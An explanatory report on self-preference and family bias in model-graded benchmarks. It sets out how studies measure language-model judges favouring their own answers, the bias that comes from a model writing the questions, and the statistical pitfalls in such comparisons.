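# Self-preference in model-graded benchmarks: when automated rankings of frontier models can be trusted

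## How language models grade one another

A model-graded benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing language models, in which a language model scores the answers. Older benchmarks mostly asked for short answers, such as a letter or a number, that a simple script could check. Since 2023, developers have used language models to do much of the grading and to write some of the questions. This saves a great deal of money, but a model that grades its own answers may score them too high. When two models are nearly equal, a small error of this kind can decide which one ranks first.

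### From question to ranking

A model-graded benchmark has three roles. The question writer can be a person or a model. The candidates are the models being compared, and each answers every question. The grader, which research papers usually call the judge, reads the answers and scores or compares them.

In an invented example, two candidate models, Alder and Birch, have at most two sentences to explain why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter, and how to keep it instead. Alder answers, "Starch recrystallises faster at refrigerator temperatures, and that makes the crumb firm. Keep the loaf on the counter for a few days, or slice it and freeze it." Birch answers, "The cold air in a refrigerator dries bread out. Keep it on the counter." Alder's answer is better, because bread goes firm in the cold even when it loses no moisture. A script removes the candidates' names,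 shuffles the two answers and sends them, with the question and a set of instructions, to a third model, Cedar. Cedar returns a verdict, which the script converts to a number. After a few hundred questions, the script averages each candidate's numbers and sorts the candidates by average to produce the ranking.

Benchmarks fill the roles in different ways. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eight models to 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians, then used the same eight models to grade all 4,960 answers. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), a model also wrote the questions, asked harder follow-ups depending on the reply, and graded the answers. Every participating model took a turn as examiner, to avoid the bias of any single one. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal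 and colleagues (2025) explain that models are used to write questions because new models reach the top of a benchmark's scale within months of its release, and replacements written by people are slow and expensive to produce.

Cost is also the main argument for model grading. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $77.81 on having two models score 2,000 answers. They estimated that human grades for the same answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming that three people each spend two to three minutes per answer, or 200 to 300 hours in total, at $25 an hour. In the clinical study, the eight models had finished grading while the physicians' blinded review was still incomplete.

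The other argument is that many useful answers have no single correct form. A script can check a multiple-choice letter but not an explanation, a travel article or medical advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences on such answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did much to justify the method, but it is an average over many pairs of models and can hide an error that appears only when the grader grades its own answers.

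Public rankings now depend considerably on model graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the independent testing firm combines nine tests into one index of model ability. Language models do at least part of the grading in tests that make up 60% of the index by published weight; test suites and other automatic checks grade the rest. For 25 of those 60 percentage points, the grader only compares an answer with a known correct one, which leaves little room for subjectivity. The other 35 depend at least partly on a model's judgement of business reports, code changes and long free-form answers.

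### Three ways to grade an answer

In a pairwise comparison, Cedar is given both answers about bread and picks the better one or declares a tie. Here it should pick Alder's. Developers often turn many such results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess that gives each candidate one number. The gap between two candidates' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. The number of pairs grows quickly, because two candidates make one pair per question, eight make 28 and twenty make 190. Some developers therefore show the grader all the answers at once and have it rank them from best to worst, as Ansari and colleagues did. A ranking of eight answers contains all 28 comparisons.

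A direct score needs only one answer. Cedar reads Birch's reply alone and gives it, say, 6 out of 10, where another grader might give it 8. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when a different model does the grading.

Rubric grading breaks the judgement into criteria, each with a yes or a no. For Birch's answer the list might run as follows:

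- Does it explain that starch recrystallises in the cold? No.
- Does it recommend the counter or the freezer? Yes.
- Does it stay within two sentences? Yes.

Birch passes two of the three criteria, and Alder passes all three. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, and some are negative, so a yes lowers the candidate's score. How the benchmark adds up the verdicts also matters. For one test in the Artificial Analysis index, on questions about long professional documents, an attempt counts toward the headline figure only if it passes every criterion, so a single mistaken yes can turn a failure into a success.

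Language models can favour their own answers even when they grade against narrow criteria, which look more objective than an overall impression. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that this favouritism moved HealthBench scores by up to 10 points.

A single benchmark can also combine these formats. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on multi-week office projects, makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index. Its graders use yes-or-no criteria to check whether a submission does what the task requires, and pairwise comparisons to judge its analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis then converts the yes-or-no results into simulated head-to-head matches so that it can combine all three measures in one Elo rating.

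### Favouritism, leniency and deserved wins

Self-preference means that a model scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants by the standard it applies to all other answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) uses a strict definition, in which the model rates its own text above another's although human readers judge the two equally good. Family preference is the same favouritism toward other models from the grader's developer or model line, for example if OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overrated answers from GPT-5.6 Terra. Both can occur when the grader isn't told which model wrote an answer, as is the case in most experiments.

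A model's high mark for its own answer does not by itself prove self-preference. Suppose Alder replaces Cedar as the grader of the bread question, and a perfect grader would give Alder's answer 8 and Birch's answer 6.

| Alder's behaviour as grader | Score for its own answer | Score for Birch's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Lenient toward everyone | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Self-preferring | 9 | 6 | 3 |
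| Strict and self-preferring | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Alder ranks itself first in every row, so its win rate cannot show whether it favours itself. Its score for itself cannot show this either, because the lenient grader and the self-preferring grader both give themselves a 9, while the strict grader favours itself even though it scores itself lower than it deserves. A grader shows self-preference when the gap between its scores for itself and for another model is wider than the difference in quality, so detecting it requires an independent estimate of quality.

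Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, write this separation as an equation. In simplified form:

*score = leniency + sensitivity × quality + own-answer bonus + family bonus*

Leniency is a constant that a grader adds to every score, and sensitivity is how much its scores rise with quality, which the study measured by human ratings. The own-answer bonus applies only when the grader wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when another model in its family did. Either bonus can be negative. The study gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.8, an own-answer bonus of 0.25, and no leniency or family bonus. An answer of quality 0.5 then receives 0.65 if the grader wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

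Current models provide examples of each confusion. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons. Most of that was deserved, because the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, but Opus placed its own answers 0.97 places nearer the top than the other seven graders did. GPT-5.6 Terra resembles the strict grader in the table. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the others did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously and moved them up the order, though its win rate would suggest the opposite, because the answers were weak enough to win only 30.2% of its comparisons.

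All eight graders in that study favoured themselves. But when Yang and colleagues compared answers of nearly equal quality from 20 somewhat older models, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together, their results make it unsafe to assume the size, or even the direction, of an untested grader's bias.

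The first reports of self-preference date from 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they concluded that they had too little data to determine whether models are biased towards their own answers. Other groups reported the effect the same year in dialogue and summarisation. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries, and linked the strength of this preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text.

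Two other biases can distort the same verdicts. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it has almost disappeared from this year's model graders, but *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts from older downloadable models reversed when the two answers were swapped. Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers whatever their merit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of the 2026 graders it covers. In the clinical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Length bias can also be mistaken for self-preference, because a model that writes long answers and favours them will tend to favour its own.

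### Three claims about fairness

Calling a grader fair can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others. In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. An open-source model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, whatever the licence.

One claim is that a grader is fair to open-source candidates. The grader is usually a frontier model and doesn't rank its own answers alongside theirs. Xu and colleagues support the claim with a translation study in which three frontier models ranked three open-source models consistently and with mostly low bias, although each grader ranked itself first among the frontier models.

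Open-source graders can favor their own answers or those of related models, sometimes more than closed models do. Awuni and colleagues tested four open-source families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, without letting any model grade its own answers. Each family's grader still supported models from its own family more than graders from the other families did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues measured the strongest self-preference in LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open-source model from the Chinese company Meituan, and the strongest bias against a model's own answers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model.

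A ranking of frontier models depends most on the claim that a grader is fair when it is also a candidate. Such rankings can hardly avoid using candidates as graders, because the models best able to judge difficult work are often the ones being compared. In AA-Briefcase, GPT-5.5 is one of the rubric graders and, at a lower reasoning setting, also the model whose score is fixed at 1,000 as the reference point for all the others. Artificial Analysis uses grading panels of three models from different developers to reduce bias toward a grader's own model or family.

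Scoring errors matter most among peer systems, which are so close in ability that a small error can change their order. Five of the eight models that Ansari and colleagues compared had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a spread of 1.25 places. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, moved its own answers up by 2.94 places when it graded. Someone choosing among those five needs to know how a grader treats its own answers and those of its closest rivals, but the reassuring evidence concerns weaker models that the grader was not competing with. The central question is whether a grader's fairness toward open-source candidates is any evidence that it will be fair when it is in the ranking itself.

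## What the low bias toward open-source models shows

Low bias when ranking open-source models is poor evidence that a grader will rank its own answers fairly. In a September 2025 translation study by Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, the frontier models that ranked open-source models were not candidates themselves, so they had no answers of their own to favour. The open-source models also differed much more in quality than the frontier models did.

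### One model as question writer, grader and candidate

Xu and colleagues tested the most automated kind of benchmark, in which a single model writes the questions and grades the answers. They built three, one each using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were among the leading models of mid-2025. The same three models were the candidates on every benchmark.

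The main task was translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little written material because models still differ noticeably in how well they translate from them. In a check on Chinese, the average grades all fell between 5.54 and 6 out of 6, leaving almost no difference between models to measure.

For each language, a model wrote 200 texts, following a prompt that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated the texts, and the model that had written them graded each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They then measured favouritism with a simple formula:

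*self-bias = the rank a model gives itself − the average rank the other models give it*

The second term is the peer consensus, which stands in for the model's true rank. A negative result means the model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it. Self-bias is broader than self-preference, because a model can also gain from writing questions that suit it.

The table gives the ranks averaged over the four languages, with the peer consensus worked out from them.

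| Candidate | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Peer consensus | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | 1.483 | -0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | 1.516 | -0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | 1.673 | -0.550 |

Claude's two peers ranked it 1.564 and 1.782, an average of 1.673. Claude ranked itself 1.123, which is 0.550 places better. Each model wins the benchmark it built, and Claude does so comfortably even though it comes last by peer consensus.

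Comparing each pair of models on the third model's benchmark gives a more trustworthy ranking from the same table, because the grader's own answers are not part of the comparison. Claude's benchmark puts Gemini slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1's puts Gemini well ahead of Claude, and Gemini's puts GPT-4.1 slightly ahead of Claude. These results are consistent with one another and give the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude. However, two of the three margins are only about 0.05 places, and each pair has only one uninvolved grader, so the results can't be checked against a second.

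Self-bias also varied by language. Gemini's ranged from -0.591 on Bemba to 0.005 on Kurdish, the only case in which a model did not favour itself. Xu and colleagues suspect that Kurdish is an exception because it has more written material than the other three languages. The overall pattern is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of texts. When the researchers resampled the Bemba texts 10,000 times, each model's lead over the other two on its own benchmark was well outside the margin of error.

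### The open-source ranks

Xu and colleagues then had the three frontier models rank Google's Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3 32B from Alibaba. The next table gives the average ranks. The figure in brackets is the rank the grader gave minus the average rank the other two gave, so a positive figure means the grader was harsher than the others.

| Candidate | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
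|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.125 (-0.01) | 1.110 (-0.03) | 1.160 (+0.04) |
| Mistral Large | 1.675 (+0.05) | 1.623 (-0.03) | 1.630 (-0.02) |
| Qwen3 | 2.335 (-0.09) | 2.558 (+0.25) | 2.285 (-0.16) |

All three graders ranked the three models in the same order, and for Gemma and Mistral they agreed to within about 0.05 places. Anyone choosing among these models would have made the same choice using any of the graders.

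The one large disagreement is over Qwen3, which GPT-4.1 ranked about a quarter of a place lower than the other graders did. Xu and colleagues call this a bias "toward" Qwen3, although the lower rank is unfavourable. It may not reflect bias against Qwen3 either, because translations with the same grade share the better rank. If GPT-4.1 gave Mistral and Qwen3 the same grade less often than the other graders did, Qwen3's average rank would get worse while Mistral's stayed the same, which is the pattern in the table.

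The open-source models were also easier to tell apart. Averaged over the three graders, Gemma leads Mistral by 0.51 places, and Mistral leads Qwen3 by 0.75. On Bemba, the peer consensus separates the frontier models by only 0.24 and 0.18 places. The largest disagreement about an open-source model, 0.25, is about half the smallest gap between them, too small to change their order.

### Two explanations for the low bias

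One explanation for the low bias is that the graders were not in the ranking, so they had no answers of their own to favour. Another is that the quality gap was too wide for favouritism to matter. The first version of the paper reported "low intrinsic bias", which suggests that frontier models are fair to open-source ones. The revision attributes the result to the gap between the strong graders and the weaker candidates, and warns against using such benchmarks to compare models of similar ability.

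A wide gap in quality can hide a grader's bias toward its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats a grader's verdict as the sum of this bias and the difference in quality between the answers. Suppose that the S-shaped curve used for Elo ratings converts this sum into a win rate. When the answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the grader's win rate from 50% to 62%. When the grader's answers are better by 3 on the same scale, the same bias raises the rate only from 95% to 97%, which hardly anyone would notice.

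Ranks hide even more self-bias, because no model can rank above first. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been a candidate alongside the three open-source models, every grader might have ranked it first on nearly every text. Its measured self-bias would then have been near zero, however much it favoured itself.

The study cannot separate the two explanations, because its two comparisons differ in both respects at once:

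| | Grader is not a candidate | Grader is a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates far apart** | Three open-source models: low bias | Not tested |
| **Candidates close together** | Not tested | Three frontier models: each grader ranked itself first |

An experiment that filled the two empty cells could separate the effect of being a candidate from the effect of the quality gap. People would write one set of questions for the whole experiment, so that no candidate gained from writing them. In one half, several unrelated graders would rank a group of closely matched models that excluded the graders. In the other half, models of very different ability would grade one another, and the analysis would focus on mid-ranked graders, which have room to move up. If the outside graders agreed about the close models while the mid-ranked graders ranked themselves too high, being a candidate would be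 the main cause of bias. The quality gap would matter more if the outside graders disagreed and the mid-ranked graders ranked themselves fairly, and both could also contribute.

A later clinical study by Ansari and colleagues bears on the untested case of a grader competing against candidates of widely differing quality. Some candidates in the study were much weaker than the leader, and every grader favoured itself. The effect was only 0.32 places for the least biased grader, and its size did not follow the quality of the grader's own answers. This suggests that a large gap in quality between a grader and the other candidates doesn't make the grader fair to itself, although answering medical questions is a different task from translation.

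A model that grades its own output does not necessarily favour it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten graders scored their own output and that of other models. Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the widest gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other grader also rated its output among the best. After adjusting for quality, the researchers found no significant self-preference overall, though the graders varied considerably.

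There are two further reasons for caution about the low bias in Xu and colleagues' table. First, Google developed both Gemini and Gemma, so Gemini was not strictly an outside grader. It showed no family preference, placing Gemma only 0.01 places higher than the other graders did, but Gemma was already so close to first place that there was little room to favor it. Second, the paper labels the open-source results only "Bemba" and doesn't give the direction of translation. Frontier models showed far less self-bias when they translated from English into Bemba than in the other direction. If the open-source models were also translating from English, low bias would have been likely whichever models were being graded.

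### Open-source models are now close behind

When Xu and colleagues ran their study, the open-source models they considered were clearly weaker than the frontier ones. In early trials, Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 could not write usable test material in the less common languages, so the study used them only as candidates. For those models, being open-source largely coincided with being far behind the grader.

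That is no longer a safe assumption. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI's new model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch in October 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

The closed models have since improved, but their lead is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the dates on which open-source and closed models reached the same benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the average lag since January 2026 is four months. The average gap in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

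The label "open-source" describes how a developer distributes a model, so it is little help in judging whether a grader can rank that model reliably. If GPT-6 Astra grades both itself and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a peer, the benchmark is much more like the frontier comparison, in which every grader chose itself, than the comparison with Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3. It is more useful to check how far apart the candidates' scores are and whether the grader is one of the candidates.

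### Bias from writing the questions

Replacing the grader with an outside model removes only part of the problem if a candidate wrote the questions. Xu and colleagues tested the two roles separately. They isolated question writing by having each model write the texts and using MetricX-QE, a program built to estimate translation quality, to grade the translations. They then isolated grading by having each model grade translations of texts that people had written for FLORES-200, a standard test set.

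| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| Graded the translations | -0.302 | -0.443 | -0.303 |
| Did both | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

Writing and grading each produced self-bias on their own, and grading produced more for all three models. Google developed both MetricX and Gemini, but this can't easily explain the result, because MetricX graded all three sets of texts and a constant preference for Gemini's translations would cancel out of the formula.

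Xu and colleagues also conclude that the two biases add up, so that a model is more biased when it both writes the questions and grades the answers than when it does only one. Their figures support this only for Claude. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both. The grading-only test used different texts, and the researchers warn that its results are not directly comparable with the others. The study therefore shows that question writing can cause bias, but not how much it adds to the bias from grading.

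One way a model can gain from writing the questions is by avoiding material it finds hard. In the main experiment, each model wrote a text together with a reference translation, which seems to have steered it toward texts it could translate. Gemini's average error score on Bemba was 2.73 with this method and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. Claude's scores barely differed, at 3.89 and 4.07.

A model also has habits of style, which Xu and colleagues call its dialect. Its texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even on different topics. The model may translate this familiar style more accurately and also prefer it when grading. The self-bias remained without the reference translations. On Bemba, it was still -0.515 for Gemini, -0.253 for GPT-4.1 and -0.763 for Claude.

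Some of these habits were faults, such as getting stuck repeating the same phrases, which happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. Gemini translated its own repetitive Bemba texts slightly better than its rivals did. The repetition remained in 81.1% of its translations, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4.1's and 94.6% of Claude's. But repetition cannot fully explain the bias, because Claude wrote no such texts and still had the strongest self-bias when it filled both roles. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes question writers' advantage to topic, style and wrong reference answers.

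Results from other benchmarks are mixed, partly because an average can hide large effects on individual models. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests how well models use live software tools, and several model families wrote its tasks. On average, candidates scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher and MiniMax-M3 scored 19.0 points lower. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the others. Its family's tasks lifted its overall score to 50.3 and put it clearly in second place; without them, it is level with the third-placed model. Some of these differences may be due to difficulty, since every candidate would score higher on tasks from a family that wrote easier ones. Even so, recalculating each candidate's score without its own family's tasks is an easy way to check whether its rank depends on them.

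A test that looks only at which model comes first can miss such effects. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicts between social roles. The researchers compared results on these questions with results on a second set written by a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both sets, so they concluded that GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own questions. The result rules out an advantage large enough to put GPT-4.1 first, but a smaller one could still change the order lower in the ranking.

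Rankings seem more stable among models that did not write the questions. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks models by how well they grade conversations generated by GPT-5.5. Using Claude Opus 4.7 to generate a smaller set mainly changed the rank of whichever model wrote the conversations. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology questions, replaced a Qwen question writer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 50 articles for each of its three parts. Among candidates unrelated to either writer, the old and new rankings had correlations of 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order. Both checks were small, but they resemble the open-source result in that a model with a stake in the outcome can still rank the others consistently.

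Bias can also enter when models check questions before use. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when given flawed information, used models to both write and verify its questions. The average pass rate was 91.0% when a model checked its own questions and 82.1% when a different model checked them. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, with rates of 75.7% and 97.3% respectively. A model that checks its own questions can therefore let through more faulty ones, or discard more good ones, than an independent checker would.

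### Familiar languages and more varied questions

Self-bias was much weaker in languages that the models knew well. When the models wrote texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, Xu and colleagues measured no self-bias larger than 0.15 places in either direction. They attribute this to the models' varied English, which makes their texts less distinctive. In Bemba and Aymara, each model uses a narrower set of words and phrases.

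They found a similar pattern outside translation. The models wrote open-ended questions like those that people ask chatbots, answered them, and graded the answers:

| Language of the questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | -0.018 | -0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | -0.208 | -0.038 |
| Bemba | -0.385 | -0.218 | -0.180 |

Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias is almost the same in all three languages.

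Ties complicate these numbers. On the English questions, GPT-4.1 ranked its own answers 0.205 places higher than the other graders did, but it also ranked Gemini's 0.122 places higher and Claude's 0.107 places higher. All three can rise together only because tied answers share the better rank. Claude, by contrast, ranked Gemini's answers 0.140 places lower and GPT-4.1's 0.170 places lower than the other graders did, and ranked its own the same as they did.

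A clearer measure compares each grader's treatment of itself with its treatment of the other two. By this measure, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each favoured themselves by about 0.09 places in English, and Claude by 0.15. On Bemba questions, the figures were 0.58 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.46 for Claude. Using English greatly reduces the bias for Gemini and Claude but does not eliminate it for any of the three. Even a small remaining bias can matter. In the Chinese-to-English check, where all the translations were nearly perfect, each model still gave itself the highest average grade, in two cases by less than 0.01 points over the next-highest model.

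Someone who has to use a model to write questions can try to make them more varied. Xu and colleagues' filter works as follows:

1. Generate about four times as many texts as the benchmark needs.
2. Compare each text with the model's other texts, using a measure of shared character sequences, and average its five highest similarity scores.
3. Keep the quarter of the texts with the lowest averages.

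To test the filter, they took 200 texts from each model and compared the 50 most varied with the 50 most repetitive and with 50 chosen at random. The table gives self-bias averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

| Model's role and texts used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer only, most repetitive | -0.240 | -0.296 | -0.205 |
| Writer only, random | -0.207 | -0.240 | -0.053 |
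| Writer only, most varied | -0.170 | -0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writer and grader, most repetitive | -0.400 | -0.280 | -0.685 |
| Writer and grader, random | -0.342 | -0.256 | -0.616 |
| Writer and grader, most varied | -0.250 | -0.265 | -0.600 |

The filter reduced self-bias for all three models when an independent program was the grader, but it helped much less when the model that wrote the questions also graded the answers. The paper reports significant improvements for Gemini and Claude in that case, but these are relative to the most repetitive texts. Compared with a random selection, which is what a developer would have without the filter, only Gemini improved noticeably. Claude's self-bias fell from 0.616 to 0.600, and GPT-4.1's rose slightly. More varied questions can reduce a question writer's advantage, but they do little about a grader's preference for its own answers.

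### Peer consensus with only three models

All of these figures depend on treating the other models' average as the truth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the study covers only three closed models and two kinds of task. They chose these models partly because human judges could tell them apart at WMT25, an annual translation competition, but the self-bias formula does not use those human rankings.

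With only two peers, one unusual grader can change the result. GPT-4.1 gave itself an average rank of 1.18 on Bemba. Gemini's benchmark placed it at 1.21 and Claude's at 1.54, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's self-bias on Bemba comes from its disagreement with Claude. Three models are too few to tell whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini both overrated GPT-4.1 or Claude underrated it.

With ranks, one model's self-preference also affects the results for the others. Suppose three models are equally good and should each average a rank of 2, with no ties. If every grader moves itself up by 0.4 places, to 1.6, the other two must drop to 2.2 on its list. Each model then has a self-bias of 1.6 − 2.2, or -0.6, which is 1.5 times the actual shift of 0.4. If only one grader is biased, the other two also appear to favour themselves by 0.1 places each, because the biased grader has pushed them down.

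This distortion shrinks as the panel grows. With eight equally good models, it would inflate self-bias by a seventh instead of a half. But a larger panel doesn't help if most of the graders share a mistaken preference, such as one for longer answers, because the peer consensus will reflect it.

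## Measuring favouritism without an answer key

To measure self-preference, a researcher has to estimate how a grader would have treated the same answer if another model had written it. When no unit test or known solution settles which answer is better, the researcher has to base the estimate on other graders, answers that appear equally good, or independent ratings. With any of these, the researcher can mistake something else for favouritism.

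### Why a grader's win rate for itself proves nothing

A grader's win rate for itself rises when its answers are better, as well as when it favours them. A second experiment by Ansari and colleagues shows how much win rate and bias can differ. Eight models each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, then ranked the transcripts, cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. The table gives the results for Qwen 3.5 122B. Its bias is the number of places by which it ranked its own transcripts above the average rank the other seven graders gave them.

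| Qwen 3.5 122B as grader | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate for itself | 72.6% | 53.9% | 43.9% | 29.9% |
| Bias, in places | +0.62 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.41 |

Qwen overrated its own consultations at every length, even though the win rate it gave itself fell as the panel as a whole went from ranking them first after two turns to last after eight. A reader who saw only the win rates would wrongly conclude that Qwen had started to favour its rivals. The win rate Claude Opus 5 gave itself rose from 51.6% to 88.4% over the same four lengths, while its bias peaked at six turns and then fell.

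### Keeping the answers fixed and changing the grader

One solution is to give the same answers to several graders and check whether a candidate does better with its own grader than with the others. Awuni and colleagues used this method to measure family preference in four open-source families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. It works as follows:

1. Collect an answer from every candidate to every question.
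2. Have every grader compare every pair of candidates twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.
3. Give a candidate 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss. If the two orders produce different winners, give each candidate 0.5.
4. Average the points for each combination of grader and candidate. This average is the grader's support for the candidate.

Four graders each judged six pairs of families on 194 questions, in two orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The results fill a grid with one row per grader and one column per candidate.

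There are two ways to look for favouritism in the grid. The row-wise figure compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three. The column-wise figure compares the support a family gets from its own grader with what it gets from the other three. The row-wise figure mixes favouritism with quality.

To see why, write each number in the grid as a sum:

*support = 0.5 + strength + match*

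Every comparison divides one point between two candidates, so each grader's average support is exactly 0.5, however lenient it is. A candidate's strength is the amount by which its average support from all graders exceeds 0.5. The match between a grader and a candidate is the support that grader gives the candidate beyond the candidate's average. By definition, the matches average zero for every grader and every candidate.

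Suppose there are F families. In a grader's row, its own family's number is above the average of 0.5 by *strength + match*. The other F − 1 numbers must balance this, so on average they are below 0.5 by *(strength + match) / (F − 1)*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

*row-wise figure = F / (F − 1) × (strength + match)*

In the family's column, the average is *0.5 + strength*. The number from the family's own grader is above this average by *match*, and the other F − 1 numbers are below it by *match / (F − 1)*. The strength now cancels:

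*column-wise figure = F / (F − 1) × match*

With four families, F / (F − 1) is 4/3. Qwen's average support was 0.563, so its strength is 0.063 and its match is 0.620 − 0.563 = 0.057. These add up to 0.120, so its row-wise figure is 4/3 × 0.120 = 0.160, while its column-wise figure is 4/3 × 0.057 = 0.076. Yi's average support was 0.440, so its strength is −0.060. Its match is also 0.057, which gives the same column-wise figure of 0.076, but its strength and match almost cancel in the row-wise figure, which is −0.004.

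| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the others | Row-wise figure | Column-wise figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi graders favoured their own families equally, but the row-wise figures make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair because Qwen wrote better answers. Across the four families, the strength of a family's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the row-wise figure and −0.24 with the column-wise figure.

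The factor F / (F − 1) also inflates self-bias measured in ranks. Dividing by it makes results comparable across studies with different numbers of families.

The self-bias formula in the translation study by Xu and colleagues and the main measure in the clinical study are both column-wise comparisons of ranks. Without ties, each grader's ranks always add up to the same total, so leniency can't distort them, but it can distort raw scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own clinical answers 0.67 points higher than the other graders did, but some of that gap may reflect general leniency. Subtracting each grader's average score before the comparison removes this leniency.

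### How much family preference the grid shows

On average across the four families, a candidate received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's grader than from the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Adjusting for answer length, similarity of style and estimated quality did not reduce the effect.

Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts as a control on 248 comparisons, and the estimate barely changed. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the graders, but the human labels were noisy, with the two annotators agreeing on only 266 of the 400 comparisons they labelled. The size of the effect also depends on which graders are on the panel, and it falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen grader.

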